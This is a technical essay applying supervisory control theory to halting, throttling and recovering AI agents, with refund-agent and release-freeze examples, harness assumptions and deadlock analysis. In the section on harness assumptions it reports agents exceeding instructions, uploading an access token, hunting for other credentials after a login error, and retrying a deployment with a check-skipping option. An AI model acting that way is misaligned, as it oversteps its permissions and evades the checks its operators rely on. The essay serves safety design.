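The supervisor can refuse "work", "halt" and "resume". The drawing omits ordinary work in R0, which leaves the agent in R0. It also omits the arrow for repair, which means rebuilding the list of paid refunds from the bank's statement. The five variants below differ only in where that arrow goes.

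**(a) Repair works only while the agent is running.** The repair agent can take R1 back to R0. But a halt revokes all the keys in the shared store, including the repair agent's, so H1 has no exit. The rule "on a fault, always halt" therefore blocks the first time anyone applies it. The algorithm begins with R0, R1, H1 and H0. The only uncontrollable event is the fault, which leads from R0 to R1. Both are in the set, so step 1 removes nothing. Step 2 removes H1. The second round changes nothing, so the fixed point is R0, R1 and H0. In R1, the resulting supervisor disables "work" and "halt" and leaves "repair" enabled.

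**(b) Repair keeps its credentials during a halt.** This adds an arrow from H1 to H0, so every state except X has a path to R0 and the algorithm removes nothing. The supervisor refuses only "work" in R1, and "always halt" is now an acceptable rule.

**(c) A person repairs the halted agent.** The repair agent still loses its key, but the operator can log in and rebuild the list. This restores the arrow from H1 to H0, and the result is the same as in (b). The model does not include how long a repair takes, so one that takes a second counts the same as one that takes a night.

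**(d) The operator's login runs through a service that the halt switches off.** This removes the operator's arrow and makes the model identical to (a). Anyone who drew (c) without checking how the operator logs in would have approved a halt that blocks.

**(e) Nobody can repair the agent in any state.** Here the two steps undo the whole model:

| Step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | X, which is unsafe | R0, R1, H1, H0 |
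| Round 1, uncontrollable exits | Nothing | R0, R1, H1, H0 |
| Round 1, no path to a marked state | R1 and H1 | R0, H0 |
| Round 2, uncontrollable exits | R0, because a fault leads to R1 | H0 |
| Round 2, no path to a marked state | H0 | Nothing |

No nonblocking supervisor exists, whatever the stop policy. The shop has to either add a way to repair the agent or not start it.

The answer to (a) takes away the monitor's halt, which may alarm anyone responsible for safety. It leaves a throttle, under which the agent keeps running while the harness refuses all its refunds and the repair agent works on it. This is safe only if the harness can refuse every refund. A team that doubts this should change the design to (b) or (c) rather than accept the computed supervisor and forbid halting. Some teams may also prefer to risk a permanent halt than to leave a faulty agent running. Researchers have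 studied that choice, and *The infimal closed controllable superlanguage and its application in supervisory control* (1990) deals with problems in which nonblocking solutions are too conservative.

All five results assume that the supervisor sees the fault. If the harness cannot tell R0 from R1, it has to treat "work" the same way in both, and the only safe choice is to always refuse it. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, also showed that finding a supervisor is computationally easy when the supervisor observes everything, but intractable in general when it does not.

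### Choosing the marked states

The harness that refuses all work passes the nonblocking test because R0 is marked and repair leads back to it. The test does not check whether any customer ever gets a refund. The designer could make this harness fail by marking "refund paid correctly" instead of R0, since the agent can reach that state only by working.

A worse mistake is to mark a halted state such as H1, on the reasoning that a halt is meant to stop the agent, so a halted agent is a success. In variant (e) the algorithm then removes only X, because R0 and R1 can both reach H1. The supervisor refuses "work" in R1 and allows the halt, and the policy passes although nobody can ever restart the agent. Any halt would pass, even one that wiped the only copy of the shop's keys, because the mathematics, though still correct, no longer tests for recovery.

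A designer may have good reasons to shut an agent down permanently, and a model can allow for this without marking every halt. The shop could add a state E, "retired", which the agent reaches from H1 only after a staff member has taken over its open claims and deleted its keys. The model marks E but not H1. Variant (e) then has a nonblocking supervisor, provided the handover does not need anything the halt removed. An agent stuck in H1 with customers waiting still counts as blocked.

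Marking both R0 and E leaves one gap. A policy under which every fault ends in retirement would pass, even if the shop wanted its agent back. The designer can close the gap by also checking

AG (E or EF R0),

which means that normal operation must stay reachable until the agent has actually been retired. Variant (e) fails this check at R1, where retirement is the only safe way out. Whether that is acceptable is a decision for the shop, but the check at least brings it to someone's attention before the agent goes live.

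### Halts that cannot wait

In the five-state model a halt is never urgent, because the harness refuses "work" in R1 and the faulty agent does no harm while it waits there. Suppose instead that the agent has a connection to the bank that bypasses the harness. "Work" in R1 is now uncontrollable, so step 1 removes R1 at once. In the next round it removes R0, because a fault leads from R0 to R1. No supervisor exists, even in variant (b), where halting and repair both work.

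This result is too pessimistic, because an operator could kill the process before the payment goes out. The basic theory can't express this, because its supervisor can allow the halt but cannot make it happen first. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) adds forcible events, which the supervisor can trigger to pre-empt all other events, including uncontrollable ones. Being forcible is separate from being controllable. In one of the paper's examples, a controller can force an aircraft to land within the next fifteen minutes but cannot keep it in the air indefinitely.

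With forcing, controllability requires that at each point either every uncontrollable event that can occur keeps the system within the wanted behaviour, or the supervisor can force some event that does. Reniers and Cai prove that a nonblocking supervisor exists exactly when the wanted behaviour meets this weaker condition, and that there is still a largest solution. Their algorithm must record the states it kept only because of forcing, and it removes any such state if it later finds that every forcible event there leads to a bad state.

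If the halt of the refund agent is forcible, variant (b) has a supervisor again. It forces the halt as soon as the agent reaches R1, and the agent is then repaired and resumes. In variant (a), the algorithm at first keeps R1 because of the forced halt, but it removes H1, which has no path to a marked state. R1 then has no forced exit, so the algorithm removes R1 and then R0. Repair from R1 does not help, because nothing ensures that it finishes before the payment. The shop could manage without a way to recover from H1 when the harness could refuse "work", but it needs one once a halt is urgent.

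Forcing also matters when a supervisor is implemented in software, because a controller often picks an event and issues it instead of merely permitting a choice. Reniers and Cai note that a correct supervisor may therefore lead to an incorrect implementation, and that nonblocking is a notorious source of trouble. For example, a policy might allow both "retry" and "call the operator", but be nonblocking only because of the call. A harness that always picks "retry" obeys the policy but never recovers. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) studies the opposite extreme, in which supervisors can only force events and observe only some of what happens.

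Calling a halt forcible implies that it can happen quickly enough, and an untimed model includes this as an assumption. Timed models add an event called tick, which marks one step of a shared clock, and give every other event an earliest and a latest time. Forcing an event can then mean that it occurs before any other possible event (strong pre-emption) or only that it occurs before the next tick (weak pre-emption). Suppose that a tick is one second and a faulty agent needs at least two seconds to prepare a payment. A supervisor with weak pre-emption can still force the halt in time. If the payment could go out immediately after the fault, weak pre-emption would not guarantee that the halt came first, because both events could occur before the next tick.

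For the shop, this means measuring how long the monitor takes to detect a fault and how long the halt takes to take effect, then comparing the total with the time the fastest harmful action takes. Forcing does not help with an action already under way in any of these models.

### Possible, certain and timely return

Nonblocking guarantees only that the system can always return to a marked state. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) contrasts it with liveness, the guarantee that a system "not only *can* reach but *will* return" to a marked state again and again. In temporal logic, liveness is AG AF marked, where AF means "on every continuation, eventually".

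*Language Stability and Stabilizability of Discrete Event Dynamical Systems* (Kumar, Garg and Marcus, 2005) describes a machine that shows the difference. When the machine breaks, the supervisor can allow a repair or a replacement. A replacement returns it to the idle state. A repair leads to an inspection, and a machine that fails the inspection is broken again. The result of the inspection is uncontrollable. If the supervisor allows repairs, the system is nonblocking because the machine can always pass a later inspection, but it may also be repaired and rejected forever.

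Brave and Heymann, in *On stabilization of discrete-event processes*, worked out what certain return requires. A system that starts anywhere in a given region will always reach a target set and stay there if three things hold:

- No event leads out of the target.
- Every state that the system can reach from the region has a path to the target.
- There is no cycle among those states outside the target.

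Nonblocking requires only a path to the target, so the system can reach the target but might never do so. If there are also no cycles outside the target, the system cannot visit any state there twice, so it will reach the target in at most as many steps as there are states outside it.

The requirement to stay in the target is too strong for the refund agent, because a fault can always take it out of R0 again. The definition in Özveren and Willsky (1989), *Output Stabilizability of Discrete Event Dynamic Systems*, suits it better, since it requires only that every run pass through the target infinitely often. Variant (b) meets this definition. After a fault, the agent returns to R0 in one step by direct repair or in three by halt, repair and resumption, and there is no cycle outside R0. If a repair can fail and leave the agent in H1, there is such a cycle, and a return is possible but not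 guaranteed.

For Kumar and colleagues' machine, a supervisor that acts only on the current state can guarantee the return only by forbidding repair and replacing the machine after every failure. They consider this too expensive and would rather allow a finite number of repairs before a replacement, which in software is a retry limit. This requires a supervisor that counts failed repairs.

A retry limit has no best value in theory, because raising any limit by one makes the supervisor less restrictive and still guarantees that the machine returns to idle. If the supervisor allows unlimited failed repairs, the return is no longer guaranteed. So in general there is no least restrictive supervisor that guarantees a return, although there is always one that keeps a return possible, if any supervisor can. A deadline solves this. If the machine must be idle again within seven steps of breaking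 down, the supervisor can allow at most three failed repairs, at two steps each, and then a replacement.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, proved that if a solution exists for any such limit on the number of steps, there is a single least restrictive one. Their example is a delivery vehicle that must reach one of two service areas within three moves, wherever it is. An ordinary nonblocking supervisor does not guarantee this, because it lets the vehicle shuttle between two storage areas any number of times.

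A limit on the number of steps does not limit how long they take. *Bounded-Time Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar vehicle ten minutes to reach a customer and eighteen to reach its charger. The ordinary supervisor fails again, this time because the vehicle may stay parked in one zone. The paper's method counts only clock ticks.

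| Return | Condition | What it rules out | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | AG EF marked | States with no way back | Endless retries; waiting without limit |
| Certain | AG AF marked | Endless retries as well | A single step that takes a week |
| Within a time limit | On every run, a marked state within N ticks | Late returns as well | Returns that are slow but within the limit |

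In variant (c), a supervisor can guarantee a time limit on recovery only if the operator's repair has one, since the harness cannot force a person to log in. Suppose the halt takes at most one minute, the repair 30 and the resumption four. The agent is then back within 35 minutes of the decision to halt it. The shop would have to get the 30-minute limit from an on-call rota. A 2008 framework for fault-tolerant supervisory control by Wen, Kumar and colleagues requires the system to recover from any fault within a bounded delay and to end in a state equivalent to one without the fault.

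Nonblocking is also limited to states the model can reach from its initial state. A halt in the middle of a write could leave an agent's memory in a state that no sequence of events in the model produces. Edsger Dijkstra introduced a stronger property, self-stabilisation, in his 1974 paper *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*. A self-stabilising system reaches a legitimate state from any starting state in finitely many steps, and every later state is also legitimate.

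Dijkstra's best-known example is a ring of machines that take turns. Each machine holds a number and can read the number of the machine before it. An ordinary machine has the turn when the two numbers differ, and ends its turn by copying the previous machine's number. One special machine has the turn when the two numbers are equal, and ends its turn by adding one to its own number, returning to zero after the highest number allowed. In a legitimate state, exactly one machine has the turn.

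Three machines each hold 0, 1 or 2. If a failure leaves the special machine with 2 and the others with 0 and 1, both ordinary machines have the turn. If the first of them copies its neighbour's number, the numbers become 2, 2 and 1, and only the last machine has the turn. From then on, exactly one machine has the turn at any time. The machines recover without detecting the failure or being restarted.

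The shop could use such a ring to decide which of several refund agents may pay next. But Dijkstra guarantees only that the ring will eventually give the turn to one agent at a time. Until the numbers settle, two agents may both have the turn, and they could pay the same customer twice. The shop would still need a harness that blocks payments until the ring has recovered, and a machine cannot detect that recovery by checking only its neighbour.

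## A worked case: an AI release agent during a freeze

A company declares a release freeze when something has gone wrong in its live systems and it wants no other changes until the problem is fixed. A freeze is a throttle on the release agent, which keeps running but may not publish new software. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, modelled an agent that works under such freezes and computed its supervisor with the fixed-point algorithm described above. In three of the five versions of the release process they tried, the computed supervisor never lets the agent deploy anything.

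### Approvals that can be spent

Gu and Zhu describe the process as a Petri net, a type of model suited to actions that use things up. A Petri net has places, which hold marks, and transitions, which remove marks from their input places and put new ones in their output places. A transition can occur only if each of its input places holds enough marks. The distribution of marks over the places, called the marking, serves as the state of the system. Despite the similar name, a marking need not be a marked state.

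In such a net, an approval is a mark. The reviewer's "approve" puts one in a place, and "deploy" takes it out. If the place starts empty, then after any sequence of events

marks left = approvals − deployments ≥ 0,

so the agent can never deploy more often than the reviewer has approved. A database field that reads "approved" protects less well, because an agent could read it twice and deploy twice. A mark can also carry a fingerprint of the version that the reviewer saw, so that the agent cannot spend it on another.

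A place that a designer adds to enforce a rule like this is called a monitor place. To limit the shop's refund agent to 20 refunds per run, the designer would add a place with 20 marks and let each refund take one. This enforces the limit without a search through the states. But if the place is empty while customers are still waiting, and nobody can refill it, the agent is stuck, so a monitor place does not ensure nonblocking. It also cannot enforce a freeze, because an incident that nobody can refuse may end the condition "no freeze is in force" at any moment. Enforcing a freeze requires the full computation.

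Single-use approvals also make it harder to recover from a failed action. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls, records such a case at an airline. A customer confirmed a booking, the first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the agent silently tried again. The check blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation, and the agent passed the customer to a human. Blocking the retry was reasonable because a retry can differ from what the customer agreed to. A designer who makes approvals single-use therefore needs to provide a quick way to get a new one.

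### The release net

The net has 20 places and 18 transitions. It starts with one task request, one reviewer, one release slot and no freeze. In outline:

```
plan --> tests + scan --> verdict --> review --> APPROVED
                             |           |           |
                            fail       reject      start (only if no freeze)
                             v           v           v
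                           ENDED       ENDED     IN FLIGHT --abort (in a freeze)--> ABORTED

|

finish

v

STAGED --publish (no freeze)--> LIVE

|

+--publish (in a freeze)--> FORBIDDEN

NO FREEZE --incident--> FROZEN --thaw--> NO FREEZE
```

The agent plans a patch, runs the tests and a security scan in either order, and requests a review if the results are good. Starting the rollout uses up the approval and the release slot. The company's deployment system then completes the rollout without further action by the agent. The finished version waits in staging until the agent publishes it.

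Two places, "no freeze" and "frozen", represent the freeze, and a single mark is always in one of them. An incident moves the mark to "frozen", and a thaw moves it back. The supervisor can't prevent either event.

A marking is forbidden if the agent has published a release during a freeze. The terminal markings, which serve as marked states, are those in which the release is live, the agent has aborted the rollout, or the run has ended with a bad verdict or a rejection. A run can thus count as finished without deploying anything, so Gu and Zhu report separately whether a deployment is possible. The process can be at 16 points, each with or without a freeze, which gives 32 reachable markings, two of which are forbidden.

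### Five versions of the release process

The first four versions have no staging step, so a rollout goes live as soon as it finishes. In the table, "safe" means that no sequence of uncontrollable events leads to a forbidden marking.

| Version | Reachable markings | Safe | Safe and nonblocking | Reached under the supervisor | Can it deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No abort, no thaw | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | No |
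| 2. Abort added | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | No |
| 3. Abort and thaw | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | Yes |
| 4. Same as 3, but nobody can hold back a rollout in flight | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | No |
| 5. Same as 4, with staging and a separate publish step | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Yes |

**Version 1.** Nothing ends a freeze. If an incident follows an approval, the agent can never use the approval, because a rollout may start only when there is no freeze. A rollout already under way is stuck too, because the agent may not finish it and cannot abort it. The algorithm removes both frozen markings because neither can reach a terminal marking. It then removes the two corresponding markings without a freeze, because an incident in either one leads to a marking already removed. The supervisor therefore has to block approvals. The agent can still plan, test and ask for a review, but the run can end only in a bad verdict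 or a rejection. This supervisor is safe and nonblocking, but it prevents every release.

**Version 2** lets the agent abort a rollout that is in progress when a freeze begins. The supervisor still blocks approvals, because an unused approval has no rollout to abort yet.

**Version 3.** With a thaw, an approval can remain in place until the freeze ends. The algorithm removes only the two forbidden markings, and the agent can deploy. But this result requires the supervisor to be able to hold a rollout already in progress until the freeze ends, and real deployment systems finish rollouts once they start.

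**Version 4** treats the completion of a rollout as uncontrollable. If an incident occurs while a rollout is in flight and the rollout then completes, the release goes live during a freeze. The supervisor can't prevent either event, so the algorithm removes both in-flight markings, and no safe supervisor lets a rollout start. The abort doesn't help because nothing ensures that it happens before the completion. A harness that could force the abort first, in the sense of Reniers and Cai, could again allow rollouts to start, provided it was fast enough.

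An approval in version 4 can never lead to a rollout, so the supervisor again blocks approvals, although it is odd for software to stop a human reviewer from approving. If the model treats the verdict and the review as uncontrollable as well, the removals spread backwards through the whole process. The agent must not request a review, because the reviewer might approve. It must not reach the verdict either, because after a good verdict its only next step is to request a review, and so on back to the start. Only the six terminal markings remain, and no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

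In version 5, the machinery still finishes every rollout by itself, but the result goes to staging, and the harness can block the publish step. If a freeze begins while a release is in staging, the release stays there until the freeze ends. The algorithm removes only the two forbidden markings, even when the verdict and the review are uncontrollable.

The order in which the computation removes markings helps a designer find the fault. In version 4 it removes the in-flight markings first, which identifies the uncontrollable completion as the cause. No change to the supervisor's rules could have fixed this, because the process had no action that someone could refuse. In version 2 it first removes the marking in which an approval is held during a freeze. This shows that the state needs a recovery action, but the designer has to choose which one. A thaw provides a way out, and so would letting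 the reviewer withdraw the approval.

Version 5 still depends entirely on the thaw, because the agent can abort a rollout in flight but not one in staging. In the net, a thaw can occur at any time during a freeze. But suppose the shop declared the freeze because of a bug in its own software, and the fix is a new version. The freeze then blocks the release needed to end it. The net passes the nonblocking test because it does not include this dependency. The shop would need an emergency route for the fix, with its own approval.

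### From the net to a running system

A proof about the net applies to a real deployment only as long as the net matches it. Gu and Zhu prove that safety carries over from the net to the deployment under four assumptions, and show by counterexample that none can be dropped.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1, initial correspondence | The first marking describes the system as it really is at the start | The net starts with an approval that no human gave |
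| A2, step simulation | Every admitted action and recorded event changes the real system as the net records | The harness mistakes a call that deletes the live database for one that deletes the staging copy |
| A3, safety reflection | Every unsafe state of the real system corresponds to a forbidden marking | The designer left credential leaks off the list |
| A4, complete mediation | Every consequential action passes through the harness, and every outside event reaches it | The agent calls the deployment service from a command line, or nobody reports the incident |

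Experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggests how hard these are to meet. In its "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. A harness that inferred approvals from conversation could violate A1 by starting with an approval that nobody gave. Gu and Zhu suggest letting human decisions take effect only through an authenticated interface.

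A2 fails when the agent or the harness is wrong about what an action does. One Claude Code user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A subtler problem is that after a timeout the agent cannot tell whether its action happened, so a net that records only "done" and "not done" has no correct marking. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) handles this by having the harness record an action as reserved before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use action while its outcome is unknown.

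Leaving this to the model is risky. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models retry safely by reusing an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second, unneeded key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes, and the tasks were synthetic, but a harness that manages the keys itself would avoid the problem.

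A3 is only as good as the designer's list of harms. In one incident Anthropic lists, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The release net has no marking for such an upload, and Gu and Zhu explicitly exclude leaks through permitted actions from their guarantee.

Agents also test A4. One that met a login error began searching configuration files for other credentials, and another, whose deployment had failed a check, tried again with an option that skips the check. Sandboxing and a trusted broker that holds all the credentials can enforce this half of A4, but they cannot ensure that news of an incident reaches the harness. If staff declare a freeze at 14:00 and the harness receives it at 14:05, the net will still allow the agent to publish at 14:03. The harness can narrow the gap by checking the freeze status just before each release. Sankar and colleagues'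 guarantee depends on much the same conditions, namely faithful observations and a monitor that covers every consequential call.

The theorem covers only safety. Nonblocking carries over only if the real system can follow the paths the net relies on. Suppose the agent's publishing key expires during a two-day freeze. The net still has a path from staging through thaw and publish to live. If the harness detects the expired key and never sends the call, all four assumptions hold, but the release stays in staging until someone issues a new key.

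The harness can also halt in a way that the net does not describe. When it observes an event that matches no transition possible at that point, it stops admitting actions and calls a human. This is sensible, because the marking may no longer match the system's actual state. But this halt is not itself a marking, so the synthesis has not checked whether the system can leave it. Someone has to find out what happened, correct the marking and restart the harness, and a stop policy should specify how.

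### When a refused agent tries again

In the classical theory, an event that the supervisor refuses does not occur. A language-model agent receives the refusal as an error message and may propose the same event again, and each proposal requires a model call. Gu and Zhu use a small example to show that the most permissive supervisor can be a bad choice in this setting.

An agent can go from the start to its goal directly or through a room. In the room it can either leave for the goal or do something forbidden. The most permissive supervisor lets the agent into the room, since there is a safe way out, and refuses only the forbidden action. A stricter supervisor keeps the agent out of the room. Both are safe and nonblocking. Suppose that the agent proposes entering the room with probability a and, once inside, proposes the forbidden action with probability b, choosing afresh after each refusal.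 The expected numbers of model calls are

most permissive: 1 + a/(1 − b)
stricter: 1/(1 − a).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, this gives an average of 51 calls under the most permissive supervisor and 2 under the stricter one. As b approaches 1, the average under the permissive supervisor grows without limit, while the other stays at 2. Capping the number of calls prevents this growth but makes some tasks fail. With a limit of 20 calls, about 41% of runs under the most permissive supervisor would use up their calls before finishing, compared with one in a million under the stricter one.

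The same effect can decide the order of the two checks in the release net. Suppose that after the tests, but not after the scan, the agent keeps asking to deploy immediately, with probability h at each attempt. The supervisor could avoid this by refusing the tests until the scan is done. With the probabilities that Gu and Zhu chose for illustration, that saves calls if

1/(1 − h) − 1/0.85 > 1/0.425,

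which means h > 43/60, or about 72%. The left side is the saving between the two checks, and the right side is the extra wait before the first. At h = 0.98, premature requests cost about 24.4 extra refusals per run under the most permissive supervisor and 1.2 under the cheapest one. The designer can impose the order with a single monitor place.

To find the supervisor that needs the fewest calls, the designer has to estimate what the agent will propose. A wrong estimate wastes calls but never makes the system unsafe, because the chosen supervisor still refuses everything the most permissive one refuses and may only add to those refusals. In the room example, a bad estimate can lead the designer to choose a supervisor that needs 100 calls instead of one that needs 2.

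A refusal can affect what a real agent does next. The agent may adapt, repeat itself or give up, depending partly on what the harness tells it. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. The models completed 72.7% of the tasks without a guard, 68.9% with a guard that refused without giving a reason, and 70.9% when the guard named the broken rule and added a hint. Four of the five models did better with the explanation, but the largest did worse. *MENTOR* (2026) goes further and tells a refused agent which call it must make first. It also suggests a better call when the agent proposes one that is safe but makes no progress.

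Gu and Zhu instead assume that the harness does not reveal which actions it would permit. One of their reasons is that an attacker who has planted instructions in the agent's input could learn from the answers. The case for telling the agent about a freeze seems stronger, because doing so reveals little and no alternative proposal would succeed anyway. In their model, an agent with a staged release keeps asking to publish until the thaw. An agent that asked every ten seconds during a one-day freeze would be refused 8,640 times. It would take fewer resources to pause the agent and make the thaw its condition for resuming.

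An explanation also cannot replace a missing permission. In a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents read-only access to records, and the share of legitimate tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The share did not drop in telecoms, where legitimate tasks needed no changes to records.

### Handing the task to a person

In their general framework, though not in the release net, Gu and Zhu count a marking as terminal if the agent has handed its task to a human. If the harness can escalate from every state, then every state has a path to a terminal marking, and a stop policy passes the nonblocking test even if no one ever responds. Counting the handoff as terminal is the same mistake as marking the halted state H1 in the refund example.

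Claude Code escalates after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. The harness stops the model and asks the user, or ends the process if the agent is running without a user interface. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. If that rate also holds in long sessions, an agent would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 harmless actions. An agent that works unattended for long periods should therefore expect to be stopped eventually.

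The person may also answer badly. Anthropic reports that users approved 93% of the actions they had to confirm by hand, and that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

A better model makes "waiting for a person" an ordinary, unmarked state. The person's answer is an uncontrollable event that leads out of that state, and the task counts as finished only when the person has accepted it. As with the operator's repair of the refund agent, the designer then has to check that no halt removes anything the answer depends on, and set a time limit for the answer.

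### Finding dead ends before deployment

A simpler version of the nonblocking test already works on the code that developers write for agents. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, built a tool that reads an agent's workflow as a graph from any of four programming frameworks. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and the edges are the permitted transitions. One of the tool's six checks requires that

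Reach(start) ⊆ RevReach(exits),

where Reach(start) is the set of steps that the workflow can get to and RevReach(exits) the set from which it can get to an exit. This is the nonblocking test for a supervisor that allows everything.

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows of their own, each with 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects, and three of those five could get stuck. In one workflow, an agent sorted incoming email and drafted replies to normal-priority messages, but the developer had not connected the drafting step to the sending step. Tests with urgent emails would never have revealed this. In another, several brainstorming agents took turns forever because no path led to the exit, which is a livelock. The tool also prints the path that leads to a dead end. It checked a graph of 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second.

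Xavier and colleagues included known bad patterns on purpose, so the five defects in 18 workflows don't show how common such errors are. The exit check treats every conditional branch as possible, so it would pass a workflow that gets stuck because its only exit depends on a condition that never comes true. The graphs contain the intended steps but no faults or halts. To test a stop policy this way, a team would have to add the halted states and the steps that lead out of them.

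A safety rule can create a dead end in a workflow that had none. *NOMOS* gives an example from online retail, where the written policy required the agent to authenticate each customer before doing anything else. The rule extracted from this policy would have blocked a list of tools until the customer was authenticated, including the two that look up the customer's identity, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. The system detected the error when it compiled the rules and took the two tools off the list.

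### A gate that contained a failure without ending it

These checks examine whether a path back exists, whereas many safety gates check only whether the next action is dangerous. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a gate of the second kind on a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by boiling. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash set purity targets for the two products, and a conventional controller adjusted the flows to meet them. Before each new target took effect, the gate copied the state of the simulation, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked nine safety limits. If the copy broke any limit, the gate blocked the new target and used the last one it had accepted.

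The model had an intermittent fault. When the feed into the column rose by 20%, the purity of the products drifted, and in 6 of 10 ungated runs at one operating point the model adopted the drifted purity as its new target. The column then drifted further, and the model changed its target again to match. With the gate on, the early target changes were allowed because each was harmless over the next 30 minutes. By the time the gate blocked a change, the last accepted target had already drifted, so the gate held the column at the wrong purity.

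This still limited the damage. Rosenthal measured the total deviation from the specified purity over each one-hour run. At that operating point, the gate reduced the median from 6.40 to 0.49 and the 95th percentile from 11.46 to 0.77. The conventional controller with fixed targets scored about 0.38 in similar tests. But none of the runs examined, with or without the gate, returned to within 0.001 of the specification by the end of the hour. In an earlier set of runs, the gate blocked some of the model's attempts to return, though this did not recur when Rosenthal repeated the experiment.

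The same fallback worked well in three of the five scenarios at the column's normal operating point. In those scenarios, the gate blocked 11 of 12 proposals per run, the last accepted target was the original specification, and the column did as well as or better than it had without the gate. Falling back to the last accepted setting restores normal operation only if that setting was good. A gate designed for recovery could keep the original specification as a second fallback, or refuse any target from which the column could no longer return to that specification.

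In the main experiment of 250 runs, the gate blocked 590 proposals, 534 of which had little to do with errors by the model. The specified purity of the upper product, 0.99, was also the upper safety limit, so any overshoot by the conventional controller counted as a violation. At one operating point with a low feed rate, this ended all 50 runs at the first step, because the gate blocked the model's correct proposal of the specification and there was no earlier accepted target to use instead. Without the gate, the model had behaved well at that operating point.

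Adding one line to the prompt to remove an ambiguity about what the model should minimise stopped the drift. Faulty runs fell from 6 in 10 to none, and from 5 in 10 to none at a second operating point. Rosenthal tested this only on DeepSeek's model and without the gate. The added line does not help when a specification sits on a safety limit. Rosenthal proposes, but has not yet tested, moving the target inside the limit by about the size of the controller's overshoot, which was less than 0.001 in every case measured.

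## Deadlock among agents and among the rules that stop them

### Who is waiting for whom

The nonblocking test searches the states of a model before the system runs. Deadlock analysis requires only a record of which agents are waiting for which others, and a harness can update that record while the agents work.

Suppose the shop's release agent has locked the code repository and is halfway through an update when the monitor pauses it. The release agent may resume only after the repair agent has reviewed the update. To do that, the repair agent has to run tests that require the lock, which the release agent still holds, so neither agent can proceed.

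```
                   waits for a review by
  RELEASE AGENT  ------------------------->  REPAIR AGENT
  (paused, holds                                  |
   the lock)                                      |
       ^                                          |
       +------------------------------------------+
                waits for the lock held by
```

A drawing like this, with an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it is waiting for, is a wait-for graph. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, a survey of the problem in early operating systems, list four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur:

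1. **Mutual exclusion.** Only one agent at a time can hold the lock.
2. **Hold and wait.** The release agent keeps the lock while it waits for the review.
3. **No preemption.** Nobody can take the lock away from it.
4. **Circular wait.** Each agent in a closed chain is waiting for something that the next one has.

The review has the same role in the deadlock as a device or a file would, because only the repair agent can supply it.

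If the system has only one unit of each resource, and nobody can share it or take it away, a cycle in the graph always means a deadlock. With several interchangeable units, such as test servers, a cycle may be harmless, because an agent outside it can finish and free a unit. Coffman and colleagues give a test for that case. It marks every agent whose outstanding requests the free units could meet, adds that agent's units to the free ones, and repeats. Any agents still unmarked at the end are deadlocked.

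*SyncPlan* (2026) describes a planner for groups of language-model agents and applies the cycle test during a run. Whenever one agent is about to wait for a second, the software checks whether the second is already waiting for the first, directly or through a chain. If so, the new wait would close a cycle, and the planner has to revise the plan. The graph covers only waits for other agents, so the test misses an agent that is waiting for an object or has run out of time.

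The shop's deadlock could escape detection for a similar reason. The repository's lock records show that the repair agent is waiting for the release agent, but the harness separately stores the release agent's wait for a review, as the resume condition of a pause. To find the cycle, the harness has to combine the two records, and the stop policy has to name who can satisfy each resume condition.

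### Removing one condition at a time

Prevention means designing the system so that at least one of the four conditions never holds. Each condition has a different remedy, and all of the remedies have drawbacks.

| Condition removed | Remedy in the shop | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | The repair agent tests a read-only copy of the repository | The result applies only to the version copied, and some live systems cannot be copied |
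| Hold and wait | The release agent releases everything when the monitor pauses it | Others may change the repository meanwhile, so the agent has to check or redo its work |
| No preemption | The lock is a lease that expires after ten minutes | A slow but healthy agent can lose the lock in the middle of an update |
| Circular wait | Every agent obtains its reviews before it takes the lock | Agents must know early what they will need, and a halt can upset the order |

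The read-only copy is the best choice for this deadlock because code is easy to copy. It would not work for an agent that has to change what it is testing.

Releasing everything a paused agent holds suits a stop policy, because the harness carries out the pause and can release the resources then. The harness must first set aside any half-finished update, or the next agent to take the lock will find a broken repository. Coffman and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which a task requests all the resources it needs at once and starts only when it has them all. That can leave resources idle for long periods.

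The repository also has to check the lease at every write and reject any write made under an expired lease. Otherwise, if the release agent resumes after twelve minutes, it may carry on writing because it still has a record of having taken the lock. A longer lease is less likely to interrupt legitimate work, but it can leave other agents stuck for longer.

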